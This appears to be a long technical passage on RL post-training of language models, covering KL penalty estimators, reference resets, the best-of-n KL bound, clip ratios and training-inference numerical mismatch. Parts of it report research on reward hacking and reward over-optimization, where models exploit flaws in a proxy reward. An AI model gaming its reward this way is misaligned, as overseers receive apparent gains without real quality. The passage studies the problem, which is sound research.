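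verl also accepts a plus sign after the name, as in "k1+", which keeps the estimate's value and substitutes K2's gradient. One character thus separates a penalty that works from one that doesn't. For a long time the plus sign made training crash at the first KL calculation, until a pull request from the developer MaxwellJryao fixed it in April 2026. A crash is at least easy to notice.

Shah and colleagues list the settings in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL that put K1 in the reward. They add that Prime-RL, another library, seems to have removed its KL loss.

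### What replaced it

Recent methods avoid plain K1 in the loss but replace it in different ways. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) puts K1 in the reward and explicitly rejects using K2 or K3 there. *Advantage Matching* (2026) also includes the log-ratio in the return that training maximizes. *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) builds its loss on K2, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient so that both the reported drift and the resistance to it are correct. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopted K2 after comparing all three on Sudoku puzzles, because the ratio in K3 can become extremely large when it covers a whole text.

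The ratio can also make the gradient very large for a single token. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy has reduced it to 0.001, then $r = 500$. In a two-outcome model, one sample of that token produces a gradient of about 500 with K3 in the loss, against about 6 with K1 in the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, describes this as the case where K3 does worst. Its remedy is to multiply K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had pointed out that GRPO leaves this ratio out. Including it corrects for samples drawn from an earlier policy and, because the software also differentiates the ratio, restores the missing half of the gradient.

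*EMA Policy Gradient* disputes the advice to put the penalty in the reward. Doing so penalizes each token for the divergence of every token after it, which the paper considers unhelpful for long chains of reasoning. It recommends a token-by-token penalty in the loss, with estimates that have the right value and the right gradient. On seven sets of questions that a model answered with a search engine, a token-by-token penalty that still used K3 averaged 34.8%, while WARP, an existing method that penalizes whole texts, averaged 10.6%. Both used a reference that was slowly updated toward the model being trained. WARP may differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due to the penalty alone.

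The paper also found an advantage for the forward KL, which K3 unintentionally minimizes when used in the loss. It computed the penalty exactly for the 32 most probable tokens and estimated the rest. The forward version averaged 42.3% and the reverse version 36.4%, although adding a term that encourages variety raised the reverse version to 42.5%. So a penalty can suit the task even if its gradient is wrong for its stated objective.

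Some developers now make that trade knowingly. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains models to answer questions in one language from evidence in English. It uses K3 in the loss but omits the second half of the gradient because that half is noisy. The paper states that the result is a surrogate for the KL objective, not its exact gradient.

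## KL distances that depend on the reference or the number of samples

Even a KL penalty with the correct gradient measures drift only from the reference the designers chose. If the training program replaces that reference partway through a run, the KL reading restarts from zero, however far the model has already moved. For best-of-$n$ sampling, a common way to improve a model's answers without training it, researchers have usually calculated the KL from the number of samples instead of measuring it.

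### Resetting the reference

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used GRPO with a weak KL penalty, $\beta = 0.0001$. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, and the model's updates shrank.

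Their remedy was a *reference reset*, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's state, its running record of past gradients. The team did this occasionally over eight successive runs, when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The clearest evidence that it helped comes from the first reset. The model kept improving afterwards with an otherwise unchanged setup, whereas extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimizer, and several later runs also changed the data, the rewards or the number of samples per prompt.

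In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) train image-reading models in three stages of increasing difficulty and reset the reference before each new stage. They give an equation showing that the KL is exactly zero right after a reset, and they regard this as a benefit because the penalty no longer ties the model to a distant starting point.

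Moving references are common. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, update the reference during training and describe this as standard practice in policy gradient methods. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the program checks the average KL over the last 100 batches every 100 steps and replaces the reference if the average exceeds a threshold. Like an adaptive KL coefficient, this rule keeps KL near a chosen value, but it moves the reference instead of restraining the model. On a chart, KL repeatedly climbs and drops, and the threshold mostly determines the height of the peaks. A model that drifts faster triggers more resets, so the number of resets is the variable to log.

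### Different drift behind the same readings

Suppose a model outputs a single number drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and each stage of training raises the mean by 0.5. By the formula used earlier for image generators, the KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so the KL between the models at the start and end of a stage is $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$ nats. If the program resets the reference after every stage, the chart for eight stages climbs from 0 to 0.125 eight times. After the eighth stage, the mean has moved by 4, and the KL from the original model is $4^2/2 = 8$ nats, 64 times the highest reading on the chart.

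Adding up the eight readings gives only 1 nat, because KL grows with the square of the distance. If the output has several dimensions, the same chart can also come from very different paths:

| Path over eight stages | Reading at the end of each stage | Sum of readings | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage moves in the same direction | 0.125 | 1 | 8 |
| Each stage moves at right angles to all earlier ones | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
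| Every second stage undoes the one before | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |

The readings can even shrink as drift accumulates. Suppose the toy color model starts at 50% red, with a reward of 1 for red and $\beta = 1$, and the reference is reset after each stage. If every stage reaches its optimum, the share of red rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. The KL from the original model reaches 0.60 nats by the end of the fourth stage, but the readings at the end of each stage are 0.11, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01 nats, which makes the model look as if it is settling down.

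*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives that, in general, the optimum after $i$ such stages is the same as for a single stage with a penalty of $\beta/i$ toward the original model. Four stages at $\beta = 1$ therefore end at the same 98% red as training at $\beta = 0.25$ without resets, although the configuration file shows $\beta = 1$ throughout.

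If the reference follows the model gradually, as in *EMA Policy Gradient*, the KL can stay constant while the model keeps moving at a steady speed. For example, if the mean of the Gaussian moves by 0.01 per step and the reference closes 1% of the gap per step, the gap settles at 1 and the KL at 0.5 nats.

### Arguments for and against resets

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, make a theoretical case for resets. They prove that ordinary policy-gradient training can ruin a model's *coverage*, measured by the average number of tries it needs to produce an optimal answer. In their construction, the base model needs at most six tries. Expected reward rises during the first phase of training, yet the number of tries grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall from the maximum reward that the developer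 will accept. This happens even with exact gradients, and with a KL penalty of any strength toward the base model.

Average reward can rise while the best answer becomes rarer. Suppose a model gives an answer with reward 1 with probability 10%, an answer with reward 0.95 with probability 60%, and answers with reward 0 otherwise, for an average reward of 0.67. A gradient step changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its reward above the average. That product is $0.1 \times 0.33 = 0.033$ for the best answer and $0.6 \times 0.28 = 0.168$ for the common good one. Both logits rise relative to those of the zero-reward answers, but the common answer's logit rises so much more that the probability of the best answer falls slightly.

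A penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this because it has to be weak. To let the model come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, its strength must shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that weak exerts a significant pull only after the best answer has almost vanished. Resets allow a strong penalty, since each stage needs to improve only a little on the previous one. Huang and colleagues prove that if every stage comes close enough to its optimum, the shortfall after $T$ stages is at most

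$$\frac{\log(2C)}{\eta T},$$

where $C$ is the base model's coverage and $1/\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $C = 6$, $\eta = 1$ and 100 stages, this is 0.025. For most prompts, the model also keeps giving optimal answers at least half as often as the base model did.

In this example, "close enough" means that each stage must end within about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats of its optimum, but Huang and colleagues note that practical recipes commonly take only one to four gradient steps in the corresponding loop. Their complete guarantees also cover only a simplified kind of model that learns weights over fixed features. The theorem about collapse is less restricted in one respect, since one bad case is enough to prove it, but it doesn't establish how often such cases occur in practice.

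The experimental evidence is mixed but mostly favorable. Ackermann and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward it trains on. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and reset the KL reference at regular intervals. A separate "gold" reward model compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, and the table gives the share of comparisons each model won.

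| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets scored within a point of the fixed penalty for two model sizes and did worse for the largest, at 49.2% compared with 52.8%.

These experiments also cast doubt on the usual explanation of why resets help. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, repeats NVIDIA's explanation that KL from a fixed reference accumulates until it outweighs the reward. If that were the only reason, a smaller $\beta$ should work as well as resets, but no strength of fixed-reference penalty matched them on the summaries. Ackermann and colleagues think the gain comes from continuing each stage after the reward has leveled off. The model then settles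 where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward, and the reward model was more accurate there.

Ackermann and colleagues explain that developers usually keep a model close to its starting point because the reward model was trained on that model's answers and should stay accurate near them. This is the reason to keep the original model as the reference, since resets let the trained model move further from it. By the rule above, the optimum after ten stages is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty one tenth as strong as the one set in the configuration file.

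Whether resetting the reference model helps training may depend on the task. But after a reset, KL from the reference no longer measures total drift, so the developer can measure that only by keeping a frozen copy of the original model. Ackermann and colleagues did this for the summaries, plotting the gold score against KL from the initial model. Measuring this KL requires one extra forward pass over a sample of outputs at each checkpoint, without gradients.

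KL from the original still wouldn't reveal the loss of coverage. Suppose the base model gives the best answer one time in six, and the trained model never gives it but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence from the base model is $\ln(6/5)$, or 0.18 nats. Swapping the two models makes it infinite, or about 2.9 nats if the trained model still gives the answer twice in a billion tries. Sampling many answers and counting the best ones is a more direct check, as in the SCOPE-RL tests that gave models 1,024 attempts at each problem.

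### The usual KL formula for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters don't change, but the selected answers have a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones. The KL divergence between the two distributions is supposed to measure how far selection has shifted the answers.

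The usual formula comes from replacing each answer with its rank $u$, the share of the model's answers that score no higher. For an ordinary answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers has a rank of at most $\tau$ only if all $n$ answers do. The probability of this is $\tau^n$, so the rank of the selected answer has density $n u^{n-1}$. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

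$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \; du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the second integral equals $-1/n$.

The formula gives 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$. It doesn't depend on the reward model, because the derivation starts by replacing scores with ranks. At $n = 64$, the result is 3.17 nats whether the reward model prefers accurate answers, prefers flattery, or scores each text by an arbitrary code computed from its letters. This exactly fits the definition of a fixed reading, since the formula's only input is $n$, which is a setting.

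### An upper bound, not an equality

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many studies had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation treats every rank as a separate answer, but a language model's answers have probabilities above zero, so each one occupies an interval of ranks. Merging the ranks in an interval into one answer cannot increase the KL distance between the two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound this way and extends it to reward models that give some answers the same score. The formula is exact if every answer has its own score and the cumulative distribution of the scores is continuous and strictly increasing.

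The error can be large. Beirami and colleagues consider a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a reward model that prefers 1. Once the selection almost always returns 1, further samples change almost nothing, so the true KL cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The last column of the table shows their proposed replacement estimate.

| Samples | Usual formula | True KL | Replacement estimate |
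|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The formula's error depends on how probable individual answers are. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 64 samples and answers no more likely than one in a million, this is 0.008 nats, so the formula is accurate for most long texts at moderate $n$. It fails for short answers. If the model gives the top-scoring answer 10% of the time, the true KL for 1,000 samples is 2.30 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. A developer can check for this problem by looking for repeated answers among the samples, because a more general version of the bound limits the error to four times the expected number of identical pairs.

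The replacement estimate uses $\varepsilon$, here the probability that the original model gives to the selected answer. Let $q = (1-\varepsilon)^n$ be the probability that $n$ fresh samples all miss that answer, and let $K$ be the value of the usual formula. The estimate is then

$$q\,\big(K + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\big) + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}.$$

Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true KL, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this. For very improbable answers, the estimator reduces to the usual formula.

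The replacement estimate corrects for probable answers but not for a useless reward model. If the reward model returns a new random number each time it scores an answer, selection picks one of the 64 answers at random. The selected answer then has the same distribution as the model's answers, so the true KL is zero, but for long answers the usual formula and the replacement estimate both give about 3.17 nats.

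The win rate also mainly reflects the number of samples when the same reward model selects and judges the answers. If one compares the best of $n$ answers with a single fresh one, each of the $n + 1$ answers is equally likely to be the best, so the selected answer wins with probability $n/(n+1)$. This is 80% for 4 samples and 98% for 64. Beirami and colleagues show that this too is an upper bound, and it is nearly exact when repeated answers are rare.

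### Plots of reward over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgments, then optimized answers against the proxies with either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO. Their influential plots show the gold and proxy scores against KL from the original model. For best-of-$n$, they used the formula to calculate KL from $n$.

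With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score for best-of-$n$ followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are coefficients fitted to the data. The score rises at first, peaks at $d = a/2b$, and then falls as the selection increasingly favors the proxy's mistakes. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 samples. The researchers chose this form using data up to 1,000 samples (6 nats), and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000 samples (10 nats).

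For best-of-$n$, the horizontal axis therefore shows only the number of samples, rescaled. The plots are still informative because the gold score is measured. They show how much each proxy improves the answers at a given $n$ and how many samples are too many, and they would show the same things with $n$ on the axis.

The rise in the proxy's own score is much less informative. Mroueh shows that if scores under the original model have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can raise the average score by more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For best-of-64 with $\sigma = 1$, this limit is 2.52, and Gaussian scores rise by about 2.3. They would rise just as much if the proxy's scores had no relation to quality, so distinguishing a good proxy from a bad one requires the gold score.

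Comparing best-of-$n$ with reinforcement learning at the same KL is harder to justify. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL for a given amount of optimization, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the two. A change unrelated to the reward increases KL without changing the proxy or gold score, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior considerably while adding little KL. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

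This finding still holds after the correction to the formula, because the true KL can only be lower than the calculated value, so best-of-$n$ used even less KL than the plots show. The positions of the best-of-$n$ peaks in nats are less certain, particularly at the far right. With 60,000 samples, the error bound is negligible only if every answer has a probability far below one in 7 billion. Short answers to simple instructions can easily be more probable than that, so the right-hand end of the best-of-$n$ curves should probably be somewhat further left.

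## A probability ratio that equals one by construction

After a reference reset, KL starts at zero and rises as the model changes. PPO and GRPO also compare the model with a much more recent copy, the *old policy*, which is the model as it was when it produced the current batch of outputs. If the training program renews this copy before every update, the two are identical whenever their probability ratio is computed, so the ratio is always one.

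### The importance ratio and the clip

Generating outputs takes roughly 70% of the time in reinforcement learning for language models, according to Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QaRL*. Developers therefore often use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs from the one that produced the batch, and the *importance ratio* corrects for the difference:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

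where $a_t$ is a token and $s_t$ is everything before it. If an update raises the toy color model's probability of red from 0.5 to 0.55, the ratio for red is 1.1. Each red answer in the old batch then counts 1.1 times, because the new model would produce it 1.1 times as often.

To keep the model from moving too far on one batch, PPO and GRPO maximize the average of

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

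with $\epsilon$ often set to 0.2. Suppose red has an advantage of 1.73. Once its probability passes 0.6, the ratio exceeds 1.2, the expression stays at $1.2 \times 1.73 = 2.08$, and its gradient is zero. For an answer with a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once the ratio falls below 0.8.

The *clip rate* is the share of tokens for which this has happened. Training software usually logs it beside an estimate of the KL divergence between the old policy and the current one, such as the average of $-\log r_t$. High values of either suggest that the updates are too large.

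### One update per batch

If the program makes only one update per batch and the training software computes the old probabilities itself, both probabilities in the ratio come from the same weights and the same code. The ratio is then 1 for every token, and the clip rate and logged policy change are both 0. A learning rate a hundred times too high would give the same readings, because the program takes them before it applies the update. The next batch's readings would not show the damage either, because the damaged model would by then be the old policy.

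The probability ratio fits the definition of a fixed reading when each batch gets only one update, because the ratio is then always 1. With four updates per batch, it is 1 for the first and can change for the other three.

The GRPO loss has a fixed value too. The original version averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the $G$ answers to a prompt. At a ratio of 1 the clip has no effect, so the loss is

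$$L = -\frac{\bar r_1 A_1 + \bar r_2 A_2 + \dots + \bar r_G A_G}{G},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average ratio over the tokens of answer $i$, here 1. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Each answer contributes exactly its advantage, so the loss is $-(1 - 1 - 1 + 1)/4 = 0$.

The gradient doesn't vanish, because the gradient of the ratio at 1 is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which differs from answer to answer. Take a model with a single logit that answers correctly half the time. As the logit rises, the log-probability of a right answer changes at a rate of 0.5 and that of a wrong answer at −0.5. The gradient of the loss is then

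$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\big(1 \times 0.5 + (-1)(-0.5) + (-1)(-0.5) + 1 \times 0.5\big) = -0.5.$$

With a learning rate of 1, this update raises the probability of a right answer from 50% to 62%, while the logged loss is 0. The loss would be 0 for an update of any size, because the old probabilities in the ratio are reset to the current ones before every update.

In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a forum thread about the TRL library, a user reported a training loss of zero even though the reward and gradient norm were nonzero. Another member replied that the model was definitely training and that TRL makes one update per batch by default.

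If the loss also contains a KL penalty, the loss equals $\beta$ times the KL estimate. It starts near zero and rises as the model drifts from the reference model, which looks like deterioration even if the answers are improving. TRL now omits the penalty by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Without the penalty, and with the original averaging, the loss stays at zero.

The cancellation fails under other ways of averaging. Hugging Face explains that TRL, unlike the original formula, does not divide by each answer's length, because that division introduces a length bias. TRL's loss can therefore differ from zero even without a penalty. In the table, the two right answers have 100 and 200 tokens, and the two wrong ones have 300 and 400.

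| Averaging | Loss |
|---|---|
| Over each answer's tokens, then over answers | 0 |
| Over all tokens at once | 0.4 |
| Sum over each answer's tokens, divided by a fixed 1,000, then averaged over answers | 0.1 |
| One ratio per answer instead of one per token | 0 |

The second and third rows are positive only because the wrong answers are longer. If the right answers were longer, the signs would flip, so a change in the loss doesn't measure learning either. The last row is GSPO, a variant of GRPO that *P1-VL* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) used to train a model on physics olympiad problems. GSPO takes the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios, which is 1 if every ratio is 1.

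### Two engines with the same weights

Both probabilities in the ratio come from the training software, but different software generated the outputs. An *inference engine* such as vLLM generates text quickly, and a *trainer* such as FSDP computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, which can change the result because computers round after each step. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. These differences carry through the layers and affect the token probabilities.

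*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines a sentence by the model Qwen3-8B that begins "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The inference engine and the trainer gave most of the words nearly the same probability. After "states", however, the most likely continuation was "that" in the inference engine but a colon and a blank line in the trainer, which gave it a probability of 56%.

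Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ratios:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})}, \qquad k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})}.$$

The *update ratio* $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio described above, with the old probabilities taken from the trainer. The *mismatch ratio* $k_t$ compares the two engines' probabilities at the same weights, and the usual charts don't show it.

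Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-Next*, found tokens on which the engines disagreed wildly. The inference engine gave such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it about 0.01, while the other tokens in the same text differed by about 0.001. With one update per batch, the calculation for such a token goes as follows:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Inference engine samples the token with probability | 0.4 |
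| Trainer recomputes its old probability | 0.01 |
| Trainer computes its current probability | 0.01 |
| Update ratio, 0.01/0.01 | 1 |
| Mismatch ratio, 0.01/0.4 | 0.025 |

The token turns up 40 times as often as the trainer's probabilities imply, and the update ratio is still 1. This distorts training even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the only alternative is one other token and both have the same advantage $A$. The average gradient with respect to the token's logit should be zero, but over the inference engine's samples it is

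$$A\,(0.4 \times 0.99 - 0.6 \times 0.01) = 0.39\,A.$$

The cancellation that makes K1 ineffective in the loss does not occur here, because it requires samples from the trainer's own distribution and these come from another. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this term *drift*, a name they take from earlier work by Marek and Ryabinin. It moves the trainer's probabilities toward the inference engine's where the advantage is positive and away from them where it is negative.

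### The reports of 2025

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in a post on August 5. They compared vLLM with FSDP on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found tokens that one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Developers who believed they were training a model on its own samples were in effect training it on another model's. A workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, followed.

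The developer MiniMax had already reported in June 2025 that it computed its model's output layer in 32-bit precision, one of the engineering fixes that Li and colleagues list. In September, the post *When Speed Kills Stability* linked the mismatch to training collapse, and in October Qi and colleagues proposed replacing BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format.

### Training collapse

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with one update per batch. Accuracy collapsed near step 300, just as the probabilities that the training and inference engines assigned to whole answers began to differ sharply. The configuration file set a clip that limited the ratio of new to old probabilities to between 0.8 and 1.28. If the trainer recomputed the old probabilities before each update, the ratio was always 1, so the clip never acted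 on any token.

A correlation like this doesn't show whether the mismatch caused the collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, from May 2026, uses VeXact as a control, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. One comparison used a 30-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update per batch and uses no ratio. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards reached 0.753 and 0.534. Only the inference engine differed, so this is the best evidence that small numerical mismatches can ruin a run.

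The same study trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and four updates per batch, so the update ratio could differ from one. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed old probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. During the first 700 steps, the KL estimates based on the update ratio were almost the same as in the VeXact run.

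One fix is to put the inference engine's probabilities in the denominator. The ratio becomes $\rho_t k_t$, and with one update it is $k_t$. In the experiment, the KL estimates then rose visibly, so the metric worked, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The study attributes the fall to updates that improve the trainer's version of the model more than the inference engine's. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, whereas none did with VeXact.

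### Rounding errors or optimization

Numerical precision is one explanation for these collapses. FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits and BF16 keeps 8, so FP16 rounds about eight times more finely. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues also favor this explanation in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), but complain that earlier work never gave a full causal account of how BF16 corrupts the gradient.

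Zhang and colleagues disagree. Their run collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16, but cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch. They hypothesize that training moves the weights into regions where the model amplifies rounding errors.

To prevent this, they lower the learning rate beforehand. In both of their models, the average answer length surged from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more within a few steps, well before the collapse. They prove that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. They wait until 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurred, then halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, whose surge came near step 110, halving every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving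 every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 is based on two models from one family, so it may not work for others.

The two explanations are compatible. Removing the numerical mismatch prevented collapse in one set of experiments, and smaller updates prevented it in another. These results would both be expected if collapse needs a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it. Nobody has yet tested this by running VeXact in Zhang and colleagues' setup.

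Li and colleagues split the total disagreement into a numerical part and a *policy lag*, which arises when the inference engine is still using old weights. The numerical part stayed near 0.02 nats per token with an engine that rounded its weights to 8 bits, while the lag of an engine with outdated weights grew a hundredfold. These runs lasted only 40 steps, so they don't rule out a mismatch that grows later in training. In *Beyond Precision*, the mismatch rose sharply near step 300.

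### Correcting the samples

Yao and colleagues proposed the most widely adopted remedy, *truncated importance sampling*. It multiplies each token's contribution by $\min(k_t, C)$, with the cap $C$ often set to 2. The token from *LongCat-Next* would have 0.025 times its normal weight. Several training libraries, including verl and OpenRLHF, added the method within weeks.

Of the corrections that Zhang and colleagues tried, only this one, applied token by token, prevented collapse, but Meituan's team found that it delayed the failure by just a few steps. One likely reason it didn't prevent the failure is that it reduces the weight of the strange token but not of the text after it. The engines may agree closely about every later token, even when those tokens follow a beginning that the trainer would almost never have produced.

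Correcting whole answers has the opposite weakness. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a mismatch ratio of 0.025 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 0.996, which no sensible threshold would catch. Meituan's team therefore filtered on the absolute difference between the two probabilities of each token. In the VeXact experiments, the best correction capped token ratios and rejected answers whose total mismatch was too large, and it came close to the run without mismatch.

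A fixed cap also treats confident and uncertain tokens unequally. Yu and colleagues show that

$$k_t = p_t + (1 - p_t)\, e^{\varepsilon_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the trainer's probability and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the engines in log-odds. With $\varepsilon_t = 1$, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 2.55 for one with probability 0.1. A cap of 2 would affect only the second, although the engines disagree equally about both. Since $\varepsilon_t$ varied little with confidence in their measurements, they use the cap $1 + \lambda(1 - p_t)$, which is tighter for confident tokens. It achieved the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

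*Score centering*, by Marek and Ryabinin, subtracts the drift directly. Li and colleagues compared it with other corrections on a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained for 40 steps on the arithmetic game Countdown. The model solved 8.2% of test problems before training and 46.5% after training without an artificial mismatch.

| Correction | Engine with 8-bit weights | Engine with outdated weights |
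|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clip, old policy renewed every batch | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The PPO row shows the consequences of a badly chosen denominator. Its ratio compares the trainer with the trainer at the start of the batch, so it contains neither the rounding differences nor the outdated weights. With outdated weights, the resulting model was 699 times as far from normally trained models as those were from one another. Without the clip it was 534 times as far, so the clip gave no protection. (The PPO runs made four updates per batch, so their accuracy isn't directly comparable with the other rows.)

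### Aligning the engines

Others try to remove the mismatch at its source. Gu and colleagues report that matching the engines bit for bit makes generation about half as fast on average. They instead have the trainer imitate the inference engine's low-precision arithmetic when it computes probabilities. They also report that FP16 weights made their gradients fail numerically. With 4-bit weights in the inference engine only, a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 45.7% on mathematics benchmarks. Imitating the low-precision arithmetic and modifying the objective raised this to 51.2%, close to the 52.1% of full-precision training, and the run was still 1.3 times as fast as full-precision training.

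Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampler Replay* that most of this work corrects the wrong side. Users will receive answers from the inference engine, so training should improve its performance, and the trainer is only a way to estimate the gradient. They record the inference engine's internal activations and output scores and substitute them for the trainer's own when calculating the gradient. Score centering is the special case that substitutes only the output scores.

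On Sokoban, with a heavily compressed inference engine, score centering reached 45.6%, while a version of their method that also gave less weight to tokens on which the engines' activations disagreed reached 55.9%. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods ended at the same level, but score centering reached it sooner. Replay without the extra weighting was unstable on that model. Adding truncated importance sampling to score centering slowed learning in most of their tests. Li and colleagues found that the same combination helped when the weights were outdated and made little difference when the engine used 8-bit weights, so the right correction seems to depend on the source of the mismatch.

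### Measuring the mismatch

Developers can log $k_t$ with any of these remedies, since calculating it requires only the inference engine's probability for each sampled token and the trainer's probability at the same weights. The average is a poor summary because it can hide large differences on individual tokens. In the VeXact study, the mean difference in log-probability was small in every batch, but the largest was close to 1, which means the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. Meituan's team counted the answers in each batch that contained at least one token with a probability difference above 0.4, and this count rose along with entropy and the gradient norm.

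Li and colleagues use the *effective sample size*, $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, to detect outdated weights in the inference engine. Here $w$ is a token's probability under the trainer's current weights divided by its probability under the inference engine's weights. If 1% of tokens have a ratio of 10 and the rest 0.91, the average ratio is 1, but the effective sample size is only 55% of the batch. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below half the batch at step 11, when importance sampling also began to fail. Their method copies fresh weights to the inference engine at that point. This prevented collapses that a KL estimate had missed because the estimate used only text from the outdated engine.

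## A privacy figure computed from noise and sampling settings

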